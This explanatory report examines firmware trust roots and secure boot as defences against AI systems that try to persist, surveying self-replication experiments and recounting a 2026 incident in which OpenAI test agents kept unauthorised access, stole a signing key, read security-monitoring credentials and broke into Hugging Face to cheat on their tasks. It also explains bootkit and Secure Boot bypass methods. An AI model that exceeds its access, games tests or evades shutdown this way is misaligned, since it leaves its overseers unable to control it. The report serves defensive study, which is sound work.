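# Hardware and firmware trust roots as a defence against AI systems that try to persist

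## Trust roots and the three ways an AI could persist

A trust root is a small piece of hardware, or of code that nobody can change after manufacture, that a computer relies on without checking. It checks or records whatever starts after it. Most phones, laptops and servers sold today have one. Engineers designed trust roots with human attackers in mind, such as a thief who installs a different operating system on a stolen laptop, or an intruder who hides malicious code so deep in a server that it survives a full reinstall. A newer question is whether trust roots would contain an AI system that tries to keep running after its operators have decided to stop it. The answer depends a good deal on what the system would have to do to persist, and on whose machine it would be running.

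### From the power button to a running program

When a computer is switched on, its operating system is not yet in memory, so the processor starts with a very small program that the manufacturer has put at a fixed address. In many designs this program sits in read-only memory, where the circuit layout holds the instructions and no later program can overwrite them. Its main job is to load the firmware, the software on a chip that starts or runs a device beneath the operating system. The firmware switches on the memory and disks and finds a loader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system). The kernel then starts the programs that a user would recognise. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes the same order in a data-centre server, where a hardware root checks the firmware before it runs, and further checks cover the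 loader and the kernel.

The operating system gets much of its information about the hardware from the firmware, so malicious firmware can mislead all the software above it. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that firmware is stored in nonvolatile memory and therefore survives a loss of power, and that a device may never receive a firmware update. Re-imaging, which means wiping a machine and reinstalling its software from a known good copy, normally replaces what is on the disks but leaves the firmware chips unchanged. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021), a guide from the open-source project behind much PC firmware, warns that unauthorised firmware can introduce persistent malware or permanently disable a machine.

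Firmware checks rely on hashes. A hash is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common procedure, gives 256 bits whether the file is a one-line message or a feature film. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Finding a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, so checking the hash catches deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. A hash doesn't show whether a file is good, so somebody still has to supply the hash of the good file and protect it from alteration.

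Digital signatures solve that problem. A software publisher generates two related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it distributes. It computes the hash *h* of a file, then uses *h* and the private key to compute a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can test whether *h*, *s* and the key fit together, and as long as the scheme is sound, nobody without the private key can produce an *s* that passes. A phone can therefore safely download an update over a café's wireless network, because it came with the manufacturer's public key and can check the signature however the file arrived. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes. Approved software with a serious bug has a valid signature, and so does anything a thief signs with a stolen key.

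In a chain of trust, each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next. The code in read-only memory checks the firmware, the firmware checks the loader, and the loader checks the kernel. Similarly, a passport office relies on a birth certificate and a bank relies on the passport, so a forged birth certificate makes every later document worthless, even if each clerk does the job correctly. The chain has to begin with something that nothing else has checked, called the trust root. The developer guide *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* distinguishes two main uses for it. Secure boot verifies the next piece of code before running it, while measured boot only records the code's hash and leaves the judgement for later, often to another machine that receives a signed report, or attestation.

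### What an AI model is, physically

A trained AI model is stored as one or more large files of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte. That much data fits on a single consumer drive and takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. To run the model, an inference program has to load the weights into the memory of suitable chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and carry out the arithmetic that turns text into its continuation. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run the trained model.

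The system described so far produces text. To act, it needs an agent program, which researchers also call a scaffold or a harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built some early ones, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) explains how they work. The agent program sends the model a goal and a list of permitted types of action. The model writes out what it would do next. The agent program parses that text, executes the action on a computer, adds the outcome to the prompt and sends the whole history back. This loop repeats until the task ends.

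A model's weights, the agent program and the code the agent runs can be on different computers. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* argues that in a large AI company they will almost surely be on logically separate computers, and probably on physically separate ones: an inference server that holds the weights, a scaffold server that runs the agent program, and an execution server that runs the agent's code. When a commercial model works as an agent on someone's laptop, its commands run on the laptop while its weights stay in the developer's data centre. The phrase "the machine the AI is running on" is therefore ambiguous, and the difference matters for trust roots. Malicious code in an execution server's firmware would keep a foothold where commands run, but it would not preserve the model, and it would be useless if the company's inference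 server stopped responding.

A working copy of an AI agent needs more than the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete replica of itself, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also includes the prompt, since a copy without instructions has no task to continue. These other parts are small compared with the weights, and substitutes for the software are easy to find.

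Ordinary start-up checks cover code, but the weights are data. Secure boot checks the firmware, the loader and the kernel, and some organisations extend similar checks to the programs that run afterwards. An inference program with a valid signature will still run stolen or altered weights, just as a genuine media player will show a pirated film. Operators can hash or sign the weights too, but they have to add that check deliberately, and it helps only on machines whose owner wants it.

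### Three ways to persist, and three places

One way for an AI system to persist is to stay on a machine through reboots and re-imaging. Surviving a reboot is easy, since any program with sufficient permissions can add itself to the list of things that start automatically. One of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents in 2023 was to write a script that restarted the agent whenever its virtual machine restarted. Re-imaging removes such a script. To survive re-imaging, the system needs something that re-imaging does not replace, such as a firmware implant, which is malicious code in the firmware itself. The chip that holds a server's start-up firmware stores only megabytes, while a leading model needs about a terabyte, so an implant could hold a program that fetches the model or reconnects to it, but the model's weights would have to be stored elsewhere.

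The AI could also copy its weights to a machine that its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Wiping the original machine accomplishes little once a copy runs elsewhere. Copying the weights out faces practical obstacles. Redwood Research doubts that an execution server needs enough outgoing bandwidth to send the weights out, and notes that an AI might have trouble finding a server to receive them. A successful copy would be hard to undo. Ordinary training already spreads many copies of a model across many chips, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Open-weight models face no obstacles at the source, because their weights are already public.

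The remaining way is to regain access through accounts or credentials. Suppose that the operators find an unauthorised agent on a server, re-image the server and restart it. Every signature is valid and the machine is clean. But if the agent is still running elsewhere and has a password or access token that still works, it can log in again. The approved software will admit it because that software is designed to admit anyone with valid credentials. A credential is also far easier to keep than a terabyte of weights, since it is only a few dozen characters long.

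How much a trust root can do about any of this depends on who controls the hardware. On its own machines, the developer chooses which keys the start-up checks accept and can cut the power. A cloud provider has good reasons to verify the firmware on the machines it rents out, but may know little about which model a customer is running on them. On other people's devices, from office servers to home computers with a good graphics card, the manufacturer or owner configures the trust root, usually to check that the operating system is genuine. Those checks do not detect an unwanted model that arrives as a file and runs under a genuine operating system.

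Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a "rogue deployment" as any running copy of a model from which the developer's safety measures are absent. Its main distinction is between internal deployments, which run on hardware in the developer's own data centre, and external ones, which run anywhere else. It suggests that internal deployments may be harder to prevent, because a company can limit how much data leaves its data centre more easily than it can monitor every use of its own chips. But they are easier to end, since the company knows where the data centre is and can shut it all down if necessary. Rented machines fall somewhere between, because a provider can switch off a customer's machine in seconds but must first know which one it is.

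### Where the worry came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a testable form of the fear that an AI could copy itself out of reach. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. Kinniment and colleagues defined the term as making money, using it to obtain computing power, installing one's own weights and agent program on new systems, and noticing when a strategy fails and trying another. They deliberately left escape out of the definition because weights might also leak or be stolen, and they wanted to know what a system could do in that case too. Their four agents, which used GPT-4 and an early Claude model, completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. That result is now of historical interest, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that it gave little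 assurance about the next generation of models.

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarise as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The focus had shifted from whether a model could perform the separate steps to what dealing with a population of such agents would involve. Meanwhile, according to Air and colleagues, companies gave autonomous replication less weight in their policies. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

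How seriously to take the worry is still disputed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies, two of which bore on autonomous replication. Those two had opposing findings, and they rated the evidence "speculative". The rating applies to the evidence, not to how likely autonomous replication is, and it covers models only up to mid-2025. It therefore excludes the experiments of Air and colleagues, in which newer models broke into test servers and set up working copies there. Those experiments make it hard to keep treating the ability as hypothetical, but they measured what models could do when told to, not what models would do unprompted.

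### Below the reach of software

Trust roots are attractive because they do not depend on outwitting the AI. Many safeguards for AI systems rely on a program or person noticing that something is wrong, and a sufficiently able system might learn to avoid notice. But no program can rewrite read-only memory, and altered firmware fails its signature check however capable the attacker is. A "trusted" component is one that everything else relies on, whether or not it is reliable. The guarantee holds only if the signature scheme is secure, the private key stays private, and the checking code has no exploitable mistakes. Still, engineers can examine these conditions in advance, on a small amount of code, and very few other defences against a capable AI offer as much.

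An AI may never need to compromise hardware or firmware to persist. A rogue internal deployment could run on servers that started correctly, using inference software that the company approved. A copy on a rented machine needs a paid account but no firmware flaw. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the models carried their state from one short-lived session to the next through public text-sharing and file-drop services. Persisting this way does not require any particular machine to survive a reboot.

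Neither consideration settles the matter, because the value of hiding in firmware depends on the operators' other defences. An AI with a second copy running and a valid password has little reason to attempt a firmware implant. If the operators have revoked its credentials, blocked copying and begun to re-image every suspect server, firmware is one of the few hiding places left on those machines. A trust root that protects the firmware then lets the operators believe that a wiped server is clean.

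## How AI systems have copied themselves and kept access so far

In 2026, three research teams built test networks, told AI agents to spread across them, and measured whether the agents could copy a working model from one machine to the next. That summer, agents in OpenAI's own test environment held unauthorised access to real systems intermittently for several weeks, although nobody had asked them to.

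### Copies on weak servers

A May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into a server and then install a model on it, two abilities that others had tested separately. An earlier team had reported a 70% success rate for an open-weight model, but that model started with access to the target machine, while Palisade's agents had to break in first.

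Each run took place on a GPU server with two containers, which are isolated from each other much like separate machines. One held the agent and the weights and software to copy. The other ran a web application in which Air and colleagues had planted a single easy security flaw, with no further defences behind it. They prompted the agent to break into the second container and leave a complete, running copy of the model and its agent program there. They tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered a request.

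They ran the same test on three releases of Claude and three of GPT, which gives a rough measure of change over a year.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
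| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The figures for the newest models are imprecise because each is based on 36 runs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4, though each interval lies above the result for the oldest model in the same family. The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs.

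The agent could not reach these six models' own weights, so none of them copied itself. The researchers instead gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to install. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could break into an easy server and set up another company's model there. It is weak evidence about whether Opus could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

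The open models did copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%). Most of the failures came after the break-in. The larger model gained full administrative control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent it assigned to do the copying found the model files in only 26%. At that stage the agents failed because they were bad at installing software, not because a security barrier stopped them, and newer models are likely to be better at it.

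Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from saved snapshots of successful copies, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed a second hop in 9% of runs and a third in 6%. In a separate demonstration, they rented four virtual machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. Without further human help, it spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. The researchers had made each target easy to find by arranging for it to appear under the same name at every hop. They ended the experiment there, with the last copy working.

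Some agents noticed that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded the weights from there instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. A limit on data leaving the first machine would not have stopped those copies.

All the copies were ordinary files and programs on an ordinary operating system, and none of the eight milestones involved surviving a reboot or a re-imaging. An operator could have removed a copy by wiping its server, but finding all four machines, which belonged to three cloud providers, would have been harder.

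### A worm that borrows graphics processors

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, and patching the flaws they rely on stops the spread. A team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that works out its attacks as it spreads (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU and needs no account with an AI company, so a developer's refusals and rate limits have no effect on it.

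Many devices on an office network cannot run such a model. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. When it takes over a printer or a camera, it installs only the agent program, which sends queries to one of the infected GPU machines and acts on the replies. Guan and colleagues emphasise that no single machine controls the spread, so removing one does not halt it. However, the worm still depends on the infected GPU machines, which are a minority of the hosts. If defenders cleaned or cut off all of them, the agent programs on the remaining devices would have no model to query.

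The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines (Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices) and let it run for seven days each time. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead gives 73.8%. Their figure for copying, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

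Success rates fell much less from one stage to the next than they did in Palisade's test. Once the worm had control of a machine, it copied itself there nearly nine times out of ten. Much of this success came from the program around the model, which people wrote. Guan and colleagues say that small models often know too little about particular systems to carry out an attack they have correctly chosen, and that the program supplies the missing facts. The program also let the worm read public security advisories during the test, which allowed it to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended. The results show how well a tool built by skilled people can spread, and are weaker evidence about what a model could do if it had to write such a program itself.

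The test network also made it easier for the worm to spread, because the researchers had planted common, real vulnerabilities on every machine. On the other hand, they had left out anything that would help the worm hide. To contain it, they used isolation, network controls enforced from beneath the virtual machines, and launch attestation, which is the kind of defence that trust roots support.

Re-imaging a single machine would achieve little against this worm. The machine still has the same weakness unless somebody has fixed it, so another infected machine on the network can take it over again, as happened with many older botnets.

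### Small models on cheap devices

Both of those studies needed data-centre GPUs or similar hardware, which is expensive and fairly easy to count. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked how far a model could get without such hardware. They targeted consumer devices that nobody manages, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

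They reported three main results, each from a different test. In the first, a model with nine billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) got itself running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. The second tested whether weak devices could pool their resources. Fifteen TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), together ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. That is too slow for conversation, but it can be fast enough for a program that nobody is waiting for.

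The third test, described in the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), examined copying across a firewalled network of eight cloud machines, each imitating an Android device. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole copying cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the imitation devices had an open port that required no login. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small to hold it.

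No single model did all three things. The model that set itself up on nearly everything had nine billion parameters, the one on the TV boxes had 26 billion, and the one that spread was too large for the machines it spread to. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, say "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". According to them, models of up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the separate steps but make mistakes when combining them.

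If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small self-copying models possible soon afterwards. They published this forecast in October and called the timing a rough estimate. The forecast is about what models could do under the test's simplified conditions, so it could come true without any model spreading across real TV boxes.

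They expect such a population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, for example, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month, and someone would have to clean about a fifth of all infected devices every day to hold the number steady. A company can do that on its own servers, but it is unclear who would do it for TV boxes in people's homes.

Critics objected more to the word "self-replicating" than to the measurements. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments had shown no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was built to succeed. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from a reporter at *The Register*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, instead took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.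 Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests had some security steps removed. Kurtzer is right that using an open port hardly counts as hacking, but his criticism is weaker for the hardware results, which do not depend on the open port.

Saxton's own experiment shows that a model can fit on a device without being capable of much. He put a model with one billion parameters, a file of 768 megabytes, on the small computer that controls the lights in his house, and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was a single informal trial with a far smaller model than any of Anthropic's, but a worm made of such models would fail at most of the steps described above.

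### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server that supplied approved software. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory.

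According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. The agents were trying to find answers to their test tasks, many of which may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents kept their access because it helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI does not describe any attempt by the agents to avoid being shut down.

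Each agent worked in its own temporary container, so whatever it learned should have disappeared at the end of the run. From May onwards, agents avoided this by leaving notes for one another on the package server. Agents in later runs found the notes and added to them. By the end of June, the notes included credentials and working methods, and a new agent could start where the others had stopped.

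On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the package server and created their own accounts on it. They also installed plugins, small programs that extend what the server can do, which let them run commands on it at any time. They kept this access until the server broke down under the load late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found the accounts and plugins. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server into service early on 6 July.

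The agents regained internet access less than two days later through a different flaw in the same product, one that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. They soon found a new way to leave notes as well. Part of the research model's training had taken place while the earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI thinks it likely that habits reinforced in training made it easier for the model to come up with the idea of leaving notes. If so, rebuilding the server could not have removed those habits, because they were in the model. Responders had cleaned the server but then reconnected it to the same models, with the same tasks.

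Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, starting from user credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, the machines that process its datasets, and gained full control of at least one underlying server. A control script on the workers let them keep sending instructions. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and private network. They used one of these credentials to enroll an outside machine, rented by an unrelated customer of another company, in the private network. Re-imaging all 41 workers would not have removed that machine's access.

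The agents also had tools and access that did not depend on any particular machine. They kept tools and stolen credentials in somebody's account on an outside storage platform. On 9 July they obtained access tokens for the package server that were valid for a year, but they later tried and failed to turn these into administrator access.

The clearest case involved a stolen signing key. The package server gave each administrator a token, a short piece of signed text, and accepted any token with a valid signature. On 13 July agents copied the private key used to make those signatures. Six days later, in a separate run, agents based on a different model found the key material in files the earlier agents had left on the server. They signed themselves a new administrator token, and the server accepted it. OpenAI says the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target". The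 target here is OpenAI's own package server, and the remark does not apply to Hugging Face, where the agents did leave a control script running. The trade-off behind it still fits the whole episode fairly well, since a stolen key can sit in a file until somebody needs it, while an implant has to stay hidden for as long as its owner wants to use it.

From there, on 19 July, the agents gained full control of the operating system on a server beneath the package service, and then of the software that manages the surrounding cluster. The operating system is the lowest level they are known to have reached. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

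Data centres start most containers from images, which are packaged copies of the software that the container should run. From 9 July, agents worked to put their own image into the package server's store under the name of a trusted one, and they succeeded. Any system that requested the trusted image could then have received theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. This could have undermined recovery, because re-imaging works only if the copy is clean. A routine restart might have installed the agents' software on a freshly cleaned machine. Secure boot would not normally detect this, since the machine fetches such images long after it has started.

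### How responders ended it

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Unusual activity around the package server alerted OpenAI at midday on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up. The two companies compared their findings and worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

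OpenAI's clean-up involved more than re-imaging servers. Responders wiped and reinstalled the servers that they knew the agents had reached, and began completely rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. In the first hours of 20 July they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, closed 311 repositories that had served as message boards, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. They blocked the test from running again and at first cut off all outgoing network traffic from the research containers. They eventually removed the package server, which OpenAI had already rebuilt once that month, from the environment, so the stolen key no longer gave access to anything there.

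By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had also shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut that down too. OpenAI moved the saved versions into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It took ten days from the first alarm to find the last version in use, even though all of this was on OpenAI's own systems and had its full cooperation.

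The report mentions no change to firmware and no theft of model weights. It comes from the company whose models caused the incident, although outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its main findings. It describes no inspection of firmware, so the lack of reported firmware changes is weaker evidence than a search that found none. The servers that the agents took over at the end belonged to a managed cloud service. If they were virtual machines, as rented servers commonly are, even full control of their operating systems would ordinarily have given no access to the firmware of the physical machines underneath.

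### How deep the agents went

The deepest access reached in any of these accounts is full control of an operating system. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had no reason to go deeper, because they could already copy files and start programs at that level. The agents at OpenAI also took over management of a cluster, which gave them more machines but no deeper access to each one. A server whose operating system has been taken over in this way can still pass every start-up check.

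Agents might still be able to reach firmware. Doing so wasn't the task in any of the experiments, and at OpenAI there were easier ways to regain access. Attacks on a server's firmware often start from administrator control of the operating system, which the agents had repeatedly obtained. The firmware's own protections would have been the next barrier, but these cases don't show how well they would have worked.

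Sceptics complain instead that the experiments were too easy to show much about real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly's reply that Palisade's test targets were weak, and Palisade's own description supports this. The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's open port, and to some extent to the Toronto network with its planted vulnerabilities.

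Others doubt that anyone could move a model unnoticed. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thought it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. The size of the transfer is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but less so for Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and would take about seven minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself more reliably than its larger relative.

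The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which had not been weakened for a test, through flaws they discovered themselves, helped by other people's careless handling of credentials. They took code, data and more credentials but, according to the public record, left no model weights behind. So far, agents have copied weights only onto machines that researchers had made easy to enter, but have relied on accounts, scripts and stolen keys against a working company's defences.

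## Secure boot: checking signatures before code runs

An agent with full control of a server's operating system can change almost any file on the server's disks, including the loader and kernel that the machine will use at its next start. If the machine runs whatever it finds there, the agent's code can start before the operating system and hide from security programs that load later. Security researchers call such malicious code a bootkit. Secure boot is meant to make tampering with these files pointless, because the machine runs a loader only if it is signed with an approved key or matches an approved hash.

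Most PCs and servers use a version called UEFI Secure Boot, named after the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, the industry standard for the firmware that starts a PC. According to Microsoft (2025), Secure Boot first appeared with Windows 8, when bootkits were an emerging threat. Most new machines have it on by default, but the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) warns that some arrive with it switched off. Administrators sometimes wrongly assume that a machine with disk encryption must also have Secure Boot.

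### Keys and lists

A machine with Secure Boot holds its public keys in certificates, small files that tie a key to its owner's name. It keeps the certificates in four stores.

| Store | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate, usually the manufacturer's | Approves changes to the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Certificates from the manufacturer and Microsoft | Approve changes to the two lists below |
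| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes | Permits boot programs that match |
| Revoked list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes | Blocks boot programs that match |

Before a program runs, the firmware checks it against the revoked list and blocks it if it matches, even if the allowed list would permit it. The firmware also blocks a program that matches neither list. It uses the platform key and the key exchange keys only when somebody wants to change the lists. Because Microsoft holds a key exchange key on nearly every Windows PC, it can send out new revocations without asking each manufacturer.

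Most manufacturers also put the same Microsoft certificates in the allowed list. One covers Windows' own loader, and another covers boot programs from everyone else, such as Linux loaders, recovery tools and disk encryption software. As the security company ESET explains, any developer can submit a boot program to Microsoft, and once Microsoft has signed it, most UEFI machines will run it. This makes it easy to install Linux on a new laptop, but it also means that a mistake in an obscure recovery tool can affect people who have never used it.

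### From firmware to kernel

The NSA divides start-up into six phases. The firmware first sets up the basic hardware, and from the second phase onwards it enforces the two lists. In the third phase it starts the drivers for storage, graphics and networking, and in the fourth it chooses a disk to start from. The loader runs in the fifth phase and the kernel in the sixth.

The firmware checks each driver and then the loader, but the loader has to check the kernel. A serious bug in the loader can therefore break the chain of checks even if the firmware has done everything correctly. On some machines, the firmware also skips checking components that have not changed, so that the machine starts faster. A blocked component does not always stop the machine from starting. If the firmware rejects the driver for one disk controller, it may still start the machine from a disk on another controller.

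Linux needs an extra step because its many distributions release new loaders too often to send each one to Microsoft. Each distribution instead submits a small program called a shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. The firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's certificate. The shim then checks the main loader, usually GRUB 2, against the distribution's certificate, and GRUB 2 checks the kernel. Owners can add their own keys to the shim's list, but only during start-up and with physical access to the machine.

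The kernel can also check the signatures of code loaded into it. *What is Secure Boot?* (Messmer, 2026) describes how Linux does this for kernel modules, such as drivers, that are loaded while the kernel is running. The kernel verifies the module's signature, checks that the signing key is not on the revoked list, and looks for that key on the allowed list, on the owner's list, or among the keys built into the shim and the kernel. Whether a machine enforces this depends on its configuration. Ordinary programs normally start without a signature check.

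### Who checks the firmware

UEFI Secure Boot is part of the firmware, which is stored on a rewritable chip. Someone who replaced the firmware could therefore remove the Secure Boot checks. To prevent this, processor makers have added an earlier check that the firmware cannot switch off.

Intel's version is Boot Guard, which Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) dates to 2014. Before shipping a machine, the manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses, tiny connections in the hardware that can change only once. At power-on, Intel's code hashes the key that came with the firmware and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If the two match, the code uses the key to check the signature on the first part of the firmware. Storing the hash instead of the whole key saves space, since a common type of public key takes at least 2,048 bits and a SHA-256 hash takes 256.

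AMD's equivalent, Platform Secure Boot, uses a small security processor that starts before the main cores to do this job. On a phone, the first code to run is usually stored in a boot ROM (read-only memory inside the main chip), together with a key or the hash of one. The iPhone's chain is particularly simple because Apple controls the ROM, the loader and the operating system, so it doesn't need a list of outside signers.

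Making a key permanent protects it from attack but also makes it hard to replace if it leaks. In 2023 Binarly, a firmware security company, found that several manufacturers' products relied on Boot Guard keys whose private halves had leaked. The owner of a stolen website key can issue a new one within days, but Binarly (2025) points out that nobody can change the fused hash, so these machines remain exposed years after the leak. An attacker would still need a way to write altered firmware to the chip, but Boot Guard would accept firmware signed with the leaked key for the life of the machine.

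### Old programs with valid signatures

A program's signature stays valid after someone discovers a bug in the program. The publisher can release a corrected version within days, but each machine will still accept the old one until it receives a revocation. Until then, attackers can copy the old version onto a machine, even one that already has the corrected version.

BlackLotus, a bootkit for Windows, got past Secure Boot by exploiting a flaw in old copies of Windows' own boot software. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not revoked the old copies, so even a fully updated Windows 11 computer with Secure Boot on would still run them. BlackLotus took control before Windows started and could disable disk encryption and Microsoft's antivirus program. It had been on sale on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022, and ESET (2023) published the first analysis of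 it on 1 March 2023.

BlackLotus keeps its files on an ordinary disk partition, which makes it easier to find and remove than a firmware implant. Wiping the whole disk deletes the files. The NSA says the bootkit also inserted its own Secure Boot values to take over later boots, so a careful clean-up has to check those too.

Revoking the old boot managers was difficult because the revocation list has very little room, typically 32 kilobytes on UEFI machines. In 2020, the response to BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2, added 150 hashes and three certificates to the list, which took up about 10 kilobytes. On many devices, the hashes needed for BlackLotus would not fit. Microsoft could save space by revoking the 2011 certificate used to sign the boot managers, but that would also block every other Windows loader signed under it, including those on old installation discs and recovery drives. In July 2026,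 four and a half years after the original fix, ESET still described that revocation as coming soon.

Microsoft and the Linux developers have started to revoke versions instead of individual files. In the Linux scheme, called SBAT, each boot program carries its name and a generation number in its signed portion. The developers raise the number when they fix a security flaw, and the machine stores the lowest number it will accept. If a fix raises GRUB from generation 4 to generation 5, one short rule blocks every earlier build from every distribution that uses the scheme. The shim has enforced such rules since version 15.3, and Windows Boot Manager has had a similar mechanism since April 2024.

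Old shims predate these rules and do not apply them. ESET found eleven still-trusted shims at version 0.9 or below. Microsoft had signed one of them for Finland's Matriculation Examination Board, which used it in software for school exams. Any server that accepted Microsoft's certificate for outside developers would have run it. The shims could load other old programs, some from 2013, that had known flaws. The developers had publicly described one bug in the shims themselves when they fixed it almost ten years earlier, but nobody had given it an entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.

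ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026 and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, after one postponement. This took 113 days even though the researchers, coordinators and vendors all cooperated. Nine days later, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a notice about another group of signed boot programs that needed revoking. Each machine is protected only once it installs the new revocation list.

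### The test key that shipped

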